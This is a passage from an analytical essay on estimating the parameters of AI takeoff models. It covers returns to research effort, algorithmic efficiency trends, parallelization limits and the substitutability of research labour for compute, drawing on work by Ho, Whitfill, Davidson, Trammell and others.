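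The procedure then identifies what new evidence, if any, is needed. Of the 62 systems of equations with unknown constants that Shetty and Braga-Neto took from a standard collection, 60 needed no new kind of evidence. A model of harvesting needed one more run from a different starting point. No experiment that the rules permitted could determine all the constants for a simple electrical circuit, so it needed a different kind of experiment.

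Drug trials show the same distinction. After a patient swallows a pill, the concentration in the blood depends on how much of the drug the body absorbs and on the volume the drug spreads through. Absorbing 10 milligrams into 20 litres gives the same concentration as absorbing 20 milligrams into 40. Larger pills and more frequent blood samples can't separate the amount absorbed from the volume, but an injection can, because it puts a known amount into the blood. When Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the procedure to a published drug model, the resulting recommendation was to add an injection.

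Profile likelihood is a way to check which parameters of a fitted model the data determine. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model. The analyst fixes one parameter at a value, adjusts the others to maximise the likelihood, and repeats this for a range of values. If the fit gets clearly worse on both sides of a peak, the data determine the parameter. A common 95 per cent interval contains every value at which the logarithm of this maximised likelihood is within 1.92 of its peak. If the fit never gets worse, the data don't determine the parameter.

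In the steady-growth case, an analyst who fixes β at 0.505 and refits gets λ = 0.70, and one who fixes β at 2.02 gets λ = 2.80. All these pairs fit equally well, so the profile for β is flat, while the profile for r has a peak. An analyst who skipped the refitting, holding β at 1.01 and varying only λ, would see the fit worsen quickly on either side of 1.40 and might report a precise estimate of λ, but all of that precision would come from having fixed β.

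A profile can also be flat on only one side. A software ceiling just above today's level would fit the data badly, because progress would already have slowed. But ceilings of 10,000 and 100,000 times the 2025 level would fit equally well. The data then set a lower limit on the ceiling but no upper limit.

### Changing an input on purpose

If a company doubled its research effort overnight, software quality would be the same the next morning, so the growth equation implies that progress would speed up by a factor of 2^λ. That factor is 2.6 if λ is 1.40 and 1.6 if λ is 0.70. Measuring the speed-up would therefore determine λ, and β could then be calculated because r is already known from steady growth. New employees take months to become useful, but a company can add AI labour in a day. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour in experiments of this kind to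 make them cheaper.

Changes in research effort that were not designed as experiments can also help estimate λ. If research effort had been doubling once a year and began doubling twice a year, software progress would reach 90 per cent of its new pace after 1.1 years if λ were 1.40, and after 2.3 years if λ were 0.70. But companies choose when to expand. If they hire because they expect a breakthrough, some of the faster progress comes from the breakthrough, and attributing it to the hiring biases the estimate of λ. Choosing at random which teams get more resources removes this problem.

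*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) studies equations in which students learn topics by practising and lose them by forgetting. It proves that for two topics, a schedule with rest periods and separate practice of each topic at varying intensity determines every parameter. Simulations with such a schedule recovered the parameters almost exactly. The simulated students followed the equations exactly, so this shows only that the schedule is sufficient if the equations are right.

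Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to the records of 25,000 real students on 39 topics. The estimated "forgetting rate" measured how often students got a topic wrong. Shuffling the order of each student's answers destroys any information about forgetting, yet it barely changed the correlation of 0.83 between the estimated rates and the difficulty of the topics. Students did forget, since their accuracy fell from 75 per cent after gaps of less than an hour to 59 per cent after gaps of more than a month. But only 2.4 per cent of the answers came after a gap of a day or more, so the rest largely determined the estimates.

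Takeoff models carry a similar risk when a modeller names a parameter after a mechanism and fits it to whatever data exist. A fitted parameter called "difficulty of finding ideas" could partly measure the growth of computing power, and if its value were plausible, the modeller couldn't detect the mistake from the value alone.

### Reading exponents from past records

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) are much more optimistic in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. In their model, the rate at which AI improves depends on computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, each raised to an exponent, and they say these exponents are "identifiable from observational series without simulation". If so, a company could estimate them from its logs without running any experiments.

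The claim is wrong for the records that companies are likely to have. The proposed method estimates the exponent on computing power as the slope of log improvement against log computing power, with capability, data and energy held fixed. AI companies have expanded all of these together, so their logs will contain few periods, if any, in which only one input changed. Jafari and colleagues propose corrections for measurement error, but more accurate measurements don't separate the effects of inputs that rose together. They don't provide methods for estimating the effect of deliberate changes, which they leave to future work.

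Jafari and colleagues also propose a simpler test that doesn't need separate exponents. The analyst plots the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability over a moving window. A slope reliably above 1 counts as evidence for a "singularity", in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. They treat a singularity as ruled out if no such slope appears over a long period and limits on power, memory and bandwidth also cap the rate of improvement in a specified way.

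Under steady exponential growth, though, the slope is exactly 1 whatever the exponents are, because capability rises by a fixed percentage each year and doubling it doubles the yearly improvement. After full automation, the slope would be 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39 with Ann's values and 0.46 with Ben's, but past data from steady growth would give a slope of 1 for both. Jafari and colleagues provide a formula for how many observations the test needs, but more observations of steady growth would only measure the same slope more precisely.

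False alarms are also possible, because software growth can rise without any help from AI if companies hire faster and faster. For example, if the growth rate rises by 10% while capability doubles, the slope is 1.14.

The requirement about power, memory and bandwidth makes the test stricter, and those limits are real. But to apply it, the analyst has to estimate from the same past data how improvement depends on capability given those limits, and then assume the relationship holds at levels of capability no one has observed.

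The result here also depends on the choice of scale. Jafari and colleagues treat a capability score and the same score plus a constant as equivalent. But if capability is growing exponentially and the current score is 1, adding 1 to every score raises the present slope from 1 to 2. An analyst could therefore change the result from a pass to an alarm just by shifting the scale's zero point.

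## Estimating algorithmic progress and the return on research effort

The steady-growth formula for r uses two rates, the growth of software quality and the growth of research effort. The growth of research effort is easier to measure because outsiders can count some of the chips companies buy and some of the people they hire.

### Chips, training runs, money and staff

Cunningham and colleagues have gathered recent figures. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, while training compute grows faster, at four- to fivefold a year. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Estimates of research spending on computing power exist for several companies, but not yet as a time series.

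An estimate of two- to threefold annual staff growth leaves a wide range for r, because r depends on how many times staff doubles. Twofold growth is one doubling a year, and threefold growth is 1.58. If staff were the only research input, r would be 58 per cent higher with twofold growth than with threefold. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's staff growth since late 2022 at 2.3-fold a year, although a footnote to the same article says that AI companies' headcounts are not quite doubling. Tadepalli allows for 1.9- to 3.2-fold. These figures also count all employees rather than only researchers, so if a company hires salespeople faster than scientists, they will overstate the growth of its research effort.

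Training compute is a poor proxy for research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into the final training runs of its models. The rest went into experiments and unreleased training runs. A takeoff model therefore needs separate data series for the size of training runs and for experiment compute, and the data on experiments are mostly in company records.

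### Four ways to measure algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and record how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. Few developers now publish their training compute, so the trend often depends on a handful of models, and one unusual pair can distort it badly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, warns that a careless analyst could compound this fivefold reduction over twelve months and infer progress of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million-fold.

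Another method is to fit an equation that predicts performance from computing power and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli reports that they found the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year (1.8 to 6.3).

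Anson Ho, the study's first author, later reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). With updated data, the upper end of the 2024 study's interval rises from about 6-fold to 64-fold a year. Ho also concedes that the study's equation treats every company's software as equally good on any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine, an objection Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

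Estimates vary with the method used, even within one paper. According to Ho's table, the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 6-fold progress a year, direct comparisons between models give 10-fold, and an ordinary regression gives 20-fold. The 4.5-month doubling in Ann's forecast comes from the 6-fold figure. If Ann used the 20-fold figure instead, her first doubling would take 2.8 months, and the time until progress is ten times as fast would fall from 15 months to about nine.

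Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments instead in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency. If the separate gains are multiplied together, the modern design should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. When they tested all the improvements together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the benefits of published innovations will therefore overestimate progress.

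They then trained the old and new designs at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Epoch AI's account, it was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. About 10.3 of those doublings come from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scale. The other improvements together gave a gain of about 2.6-fold over eleven years.

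A fourth method uses the price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked what customers paid for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models whose weights anyone can download. Tadepalli reports that after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, the remaining gain was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The raw prices of fixed capabilities fall much faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score, but those falls also include cheaper hardware, changes in what sellers charge, and extra training that makes a small model cheap to run.

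| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language-model performance before post-training | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, or 1.5–64× with later data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Score on a combined capability scale | 6× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, all changes | Training accuracy, at 2023 scale | 2.1× | None given |
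| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, without scale-dependent changes | Training accuracy | 1.09× | None given |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Score on science questions, per unit of running cost | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Ho's overall judgement (2026) | Capability, counting all training | 10× | 2–50× |

Ho's tenfold estimate is the highest in the table. It is based on his judgement, and he tries to include post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a reasoning system or an assistant. Ho gives the range as an 80 per cent interval but suggests that it is rough.

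### Why the answers differ by an order of magnitude

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as software progress. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, but companies had kept building larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly quadrupled when computing power rose 30-fold, which takes about two and a half years at the historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. An analyst would therefore measure software progress of about 1.8-fold a year with the LSTM as the baseline and none with the transformer, and both measurements would be correct.

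The evidence for this scale effect is good at small scales but weak at large ones. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had 29 million parameters, and their extrapolation to the large runs of 2023 covers at least five orders of magnitude. They revised their total from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold between versions of the paper. The 2.6-fold remainder hardly changed, but it excludes better training data, which they think might be worth up to threefold, and post-training, which they did not study.

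Other evidence suggests that progress at a fixed small scale can be fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Most developers have had little reason to work on small training runs, since they could afford larger ones every year. The scale effect may therefore partly reflect researchers' goals, and they might find different improvements if their stock of chips stopped growing.

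Better data probably explains another part of the disagreement. At tenfold a year, software efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone produced such a gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs, and thinks better training data accounts for much of it. Companies now filter their data heavily, pay for specialised training tasks and generate training text with other models.

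Some of those gains depend on what the analyst counts as training compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30-fold. But that calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute a company needs to catch up with an existing model, but it doesn't let the company at the frontier use a thirtieth of the compute to train a better model than anyone has built, as a 30-fold rise in software efficiency would in a takeoff model.

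### Which estimate each model needs

The Full Takeoff Model, GATE, the AI Futures Model and METR's small model all multiply training compute by software efficiency. The right growth rate for efficiency in these models is the one at the scale of the largest training runs, including gains from data and post-training. It should also include gains that appear only at large scale, as long as training runs keep growing. A rate of 3- to 10-fold a year seems reasonable, and Kwa's guess for January 2026, fivefold, is within that range. A modeller can't use the same rate to estimate what would happen if chip supplies stopped growing, because the part that depends on growing training runs would disappear.

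Ann and Ben also need an estimate of inference efficiency, which is how little computing power a trained model needs to do a given piece of work. The number of AI researchers that a company can run on its chips depends on it. The price study comes closest to measuring inference efficiency. Tadepalli, whose model also uses it, gives the price study half the weight and divides the rest among three training-based estimates. One of these comes from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given accuracy has halved every nine months. The weighted average is an efficiency improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

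The average includes the slow 1.09-fold rate from the retraining experiments. If Tadepalli used only the price study, r would be 1.36, and if he used only that slow rate, it would be 0.10. The 0.10 is too low as a forecast because it leaves out data and post-training, but it shows how much the estimate of r depends on whether past gains needed larger training runs.

### Estimating r from papers and from company accounts

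Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways. For the first, they counted research papers in three fields of AI and treated growth in papers as growth in research effort. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it with the data. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include 1, and the third, for language models, lies just above 1.

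The exponents are less credible than their ratio, r. A λ above 1, like the 1.40 in Ann's forecast, implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the data still determine r. Even if they do, Ann's forecast of speed uses the individual exponents.

The second method uses OpenAI's accounts from 2022 to 2025 and needs only four numbers. In doublings a year, spending on computing power grew by 1.88, staff by 1.23, and software efficiency by 1.59, which is the familiar threefold. The fourth number is the weight of computing power in research effort. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives computing power a share of 59 per cent. A broader calculation that counts only research staff and includes their shares in the company gives 75 per cent.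 Ho and Whitfill use 67 per cent, so

growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.88 + 0.33 × 1.23 = 1.67 doublings a year

r = 1.59 / 1.67 ≈ 0.95

The weight has little effect on r here, because staff and computing power grew at fairly similar rates. With a weight of 59 per cent r is 0.99, and with 75 per cent it is 0.93. The weight matters far more for what happens afterwards, when AI labour grows and the number of chips doesn't. The estimate of r is much more sensitive to the rate of software progress. If software improved 2-fold a year, r would be 0.6, at 10-fold it would be 2.0, and at 50-fold it would be 3.4. The calculation therefore gives a fizzle at the slow end of Ho's 80 per cent interval and a rapid explosion at the fast end.

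Ho says that replacing the threefold figure with tenfold should raise estimates of r "several-fold". In this calculation, r only about doubles, because tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings and threefold growth is 1.6. Ho also says progress may have been slower in the years when analysts measured research effort, which could make the increase even smaller.

A smaller problem, which Ho and Whitfill also seem to have overlooked, is that they measure computing power in dollars, though a dollar buys more of it every year. If prices fell at the 1.3-fold rate from the study of running costs, research effort grew faster than the dollar figures show, and r falls from 0.95 to about 0.83.

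| Source | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers, reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.95 | 0.6–3.4 with Ho's 2- to 50-fold software progress |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
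| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Inference efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The chess estimate has the best data on output, because chess programs have played each other for decades, producing a continuous series of ratings. It is the lowest estimate in the table, but it is weak evidence that r is below 1 for AI research in general, because its interval extends just above 1 and chess programs are very different from language models.

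Tadepalli's figure covers only the efficiency half of that model. The return for capability, which also has to exceed 1 for an explosion, is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

### Which way each bias pushes

The most serious of these biases is probably that software gets credit for gains that come from growth in computing power, which makes r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Analysts usually equate capability with effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute. Suppose instead that capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, and that A is always larger. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, capability grows 16-fold. An analyst using the standard formula would attribute a factor of four to computing power and the remaining factor of four to software. But if T stopped growing, capability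 would stop growing too, however good the algorithms became.

Research outside the measured field usually has the opposite effect. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, and OpenAI draws on work by academics who aren't on its payroll. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of research effort and raise r. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. If that were the right measure of effort, the same software progress would give an r of 4.4 instead of 1.07. That figure probably understates the growth in effort, because academic ideas that work on small models often don't help with the largest ones. As Chan and colleagues note, drawing the boundary of a field wrongly can bias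 r in either direction, depending on whether the number of researchers left out grows faster or more slowly than the number counted.

Leaving out post-training makes measured progress too slow and r too low. The omitted gains are probably substantial. Early reasoning models reached the same scores on science and mathematics benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, according to an estimate in Ho's table. But adding these gains without counting the research behind them would overestimate r. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, and Ho and Whitfill's measure of effort leaves out this spending. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the gains, since developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests.

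Using training efficiency in place of inference efficiency may bias estimates of r, but the direction is unclear. So far the two seem to have improved at similar rates, 2.7-fold and 3.2-fold a year, though the uncertainty intervals are wide and the periods hardly overlap. It is harder to determine how much a gain in training efficiency helps an AI company's research. The gain lets the company train a more capable system on the same chips, but doesn't directly let it run more copies. Most modellers assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. This assumption makes r too low if more capable systems help research more than additional copies do, but could make it too high if more capable systems also cost more to run.

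Analysts can't calculate the net effect of these biases. The scale effect could push r well below 1, while a broader count of researchers or a full accounting of post-training could push it well above. With chips held fixed, the evidence narrows r only to perhaps 0.5 to 3, and even that requires some judgement about which estimates to discard.

### What estimates near 1 show

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the case that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson's range for r starts at 1. Most of the other central estimates are also at or above 1, even though they are based on different fields and measures of effort. Eth and Davidson add that earlier work relied on threefold software progress a year, which now looks too slow.

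Several of these estimates share an input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for language models and for OpenAI both use the threefold rate from the 2024 study of 231 models. So does the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who get an r of 1 by assuming that research effort also triples. If the threefold rate is wrong, all three estimates are wrong. Two more estimates in the table come from computer vision. Anson Ho, a co-author of most of the underlying studies, still thinks an explosion is possible, but he thinks it less likely than he did before the review because past progress may have depended on larger training runs.

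Sceptics make the more basic objection that the growth equation itself may fail, since economists have checked it only against slow growth. In the United States, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that β was 3.1 over this period if λ is 1. This implies an r of about 0.32, far below most estimates for AI. But r depends on what the analyst counts as output (Davidson's estimate for computing hardware, for example, is about 5), so the comparison doesn't show that the AI estimates are too high.

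The objection is stronger when it concerns the shape of the equation, because it is hard to tell which equation is right from data in which research effort has only grown slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers an equation in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of research effort and ideas never get harder to find. In that equation, multiplying research effort by ten million raises productivity growth from about 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. In the usual equation with λ = 1, the same change would immediately make progress ten million times as fast.

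AI companies have doubled or tripled their staff every year, so the AI estimates already come from much faster growth than the economy's. This makes them more relevant to rapid growth, but applying them to an automated workforce still requires extrapolation, because that workforce could be a thousand times larger than today's within a short time. Most of the AI estimates also use a single average rate of software progress. Calculating r from that average requires assuming that the equation is correct, so the result can't test the equation.

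The sceptics are right that current estimates of r can't support a confident forecast, but they also lack good evidence that r is below 1. A modeller who needs a central value could reasonably choose 1, provided the forecast also shows the results for r = 0.5 and r = 2.

### A limit on parallel research

The growth equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. A robot factory can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many engineers it hires, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, often several times over. Better tools shorten this sequence. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once.

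Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which includes everything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. Effective research effort is then limited by either the number of researchers or the number whose work current tools can divide up and combine, whichever is smaller. After full automation, the usual result holds if this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

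A small change to Ann's equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows in proportion to A^φ, and this limit applies from the start. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λφ−β). With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, φ = 1 gives Ann's original forecast, in which progress becomes ten times as fast after 15 months. At φ = 0.8, the same speed-up takes about 53 months. At φ = 0.72, the rate of progress stays nearly constant, and below that it falls, although r is still 1.39.

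In Trammell's model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. So even a perfect measurement of the two historical growth rates might not be enough to determine whether an explosion would occur.

The extra parameter, φ, is harder to estimate than r because past research gives little information about it. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, in which case φ had no effect on past progress. Data from human teams may also be a poor guide to automated ones. AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments, which could make them much easier to coordinate. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

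Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work. Researchers would have to distinguish the effect of this duplication from that of running out of easy improvements. One round of the experiment would show only where the limit is now. To estimate φ, they would have to repeat it as coordination tools improved and see how fast the limit rises. Even then, the result might not apply to the largest models, whose training runs can take three months or more no matter how many researchers are waiting for the results.

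## Estimating whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power

Even if a million AI researchers could coordinate perfectly, they would still have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. How much they could speed up progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Economists usually model this with the constant-elasticity production function, which combines computing power K and labour L into research effort E:

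E = (a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here a is the weight of computing power when K and L both start at 1. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula describes a researcher who spends half of every project thinking and the other half waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster removes almost all of the thinking time but doesn't shorten the wait, so output roughly doubles. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and with equal weights research effort grows with the square root of labour. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

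| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 32-fold ceiling at σ = 0.83 is the limit of about thirtyfold given in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* It also depends on giving research labour and computing power equal weights. With Ben's weight of two thirds on computing power, it drops to 7.6-fold at the same σ. Davidson argues that equal weights are roughly right because companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and researchers keep asking for more chips, so more of either input must be valuable.

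Whitfill and Wu work out when a software intelligence explosion can happen with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, it is (1−a) × r > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. But research effort can grow a lot before it nears the ceiling. At σ = 0.83, a tenfold increase in labour achieves nearly as much as it would at σ = 1.

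### Two answers from the same purchases

The most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research uses what companies bought as prices changed. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants to do, which implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + a constant

If chips halve in price relative to wages, a company should buy six times as much computing power per employee at σ = 2.58, 1.4 times as much at σ = 0.5, and the same amount at σ = 0. The slope of the line is therefore an estimate of σ.

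The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the date ranges in the paper add up to only 25. Headcounts come from a commercial database and include all staff, not just researchers. Wages come from financial statements for most of DeepMind's history and OpenAI's early years, and otherwise largely from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing power is the rental rate per operation of the chips each company was probably using.

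Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis with two definitions of K. In the first version, K is the computing power available for research. In the second, K is the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, because larger models may need larger experiments. The second version also adds training compute to the regression as a control. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ, using computing power | σ, using frontier-scale experiments |
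|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The main estimate in the first version implies that labour can easily replace computing power. In the second, σ is indistinguishable from 0 (the model doesn't allow negative values), which implies that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more frontier-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative estimates as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That isn't quite right for the estimate of 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, unlike the first version's main estimate, although its standard error is too large to exclude 1.

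The same purchases can support both answers, depending on whether we count computing power or experiments. Suppose a company's staff grows fourfold, chips fall to a quarter of their former price relative to wages, and its research compute and the size of its training runs both grow 64-fold. Computing power per employee has risen 16-fold while its relative price has fallen fourfold. Since 4^2 = 16, σ is 2. But each frontier-scale experiment now needs 64 times the computing power, so the number of experiments hasn't changed and experiments per employee have fallen to a quarter. With chips at a quarter of the price, each experiment costs 16 times as much relative to wages. Since 16^0.5 = 4, σ is 0.5.

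Another decade of the same trends would fit both versions equally well and make both estimates look more precise. To choose between them, an analyst needs a period when chip prices and the size of training runs moved separately, such as one when chips got cheaper but the largest models stayed the same size.

The one argument Whitfill and Wu offer for the frontier version is weaker than it seems. They argue that if raw computing power were the right input, adding training compute as a control shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed a great deal. However, they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The control is therefore also part of the quantity the regression is meant to explain, and adding it would shift the estimate even if the first version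 were correct. This overlap also helps explain why the frontier version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

Assuming a ratio of one third also makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, although that number is the input whose effect they want to measure. The estimate for OpenAI cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts the ratio at nine rather than a third, but a constant error doesn't matter because the constant term absorbs it. A ratio that changed over the decade would bias the results, and more observations constructed in the same way would have the same flaw.

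Estimates based on prices can also be biased, because if researchers learned to make better use of chips, their wages and their use of computing power could rise together even if neither input could replace the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to remove this effect by using only the variation in pay that follows local wages for skilled workers. The estimates changed very little, but the correction doesn't show which version is right.

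### What a two-thirds share does to r

Without a reliable estimate of σ, a modeller could assume σ = 1, as Ho and Whitfill did when they adjusted their estimates of r for computing power. As in Ben's forecast, a weight of two thirds on computing power then cuts the effective return to a third of r. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the estimate based on OpenAI's accounts from 0.95 to 0.32.

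An explosion then requires r to be above 3. The threshold is 2.4 at the low end of their range for the weight (0.59) and 4 at the high end (0.75). This adjustment makes an explosion look unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the interval for r in language models extends up to 3.21.

The weight comes from computing power's share of spending, which stays constant only if σ is 1. If σ is 0.83 and the share starts at two thirds, a thousandfold increase in labour raises computing power's share of the contribution to research to 89 per cent, which reduces the effective return to 11 per cent of r. If σ is above 1, the share falls as labour grows, and the effective return approaches r.

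### Ways round the bottleneck

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries exaggerate the problem. He says they put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which gives ceilings between 2-fold and 100-fold. These estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. In the formula with σ = 0.83 and equal weights, a company would need a hundred times as many employees for the same gain.

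His most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to A, so research effort does too, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is therefore again r > 1.

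That reply fails if useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Better algorithms improve the efficiency of both equally, so a company can't fit any more frontier-scale experiments into its budget. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years. The world can therefore now run fewer such experiments, yet software progress hasn't slowed. But the growth in training runs may have produced part of the measured progress. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to find improvements that work at scale.

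Researchers might also avoid large experiments by designing better small ones, stopping failures early, or improving the software around a model instead of the model itself. Davidson calls the constant-elasticity function a "weakest link" model and thinks AI may be closer to a "strongest link" case, where one route that needs little computing power is enough. Companies would also have time to reorganise their work. Long-run estimates of σ in other industries tend to be higher because firms invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs, and Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to develop such methods in days or weeks.

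In the comments on Davidson's post, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised an objection to low values of σ that is harder to answer. Computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by three or four. If the two inputs had started with equal shares of spending, computing power's share would have fallen to about 11 per cent at σ = 0.83 and to almost nothing at σ = 0.5. Its actual share at OpenAI in 2024 was well over half. Davidson found this objection compelling when the input is raw computing power, but less so when it is the number of frontier-scale experiments, because that number has changed far less.

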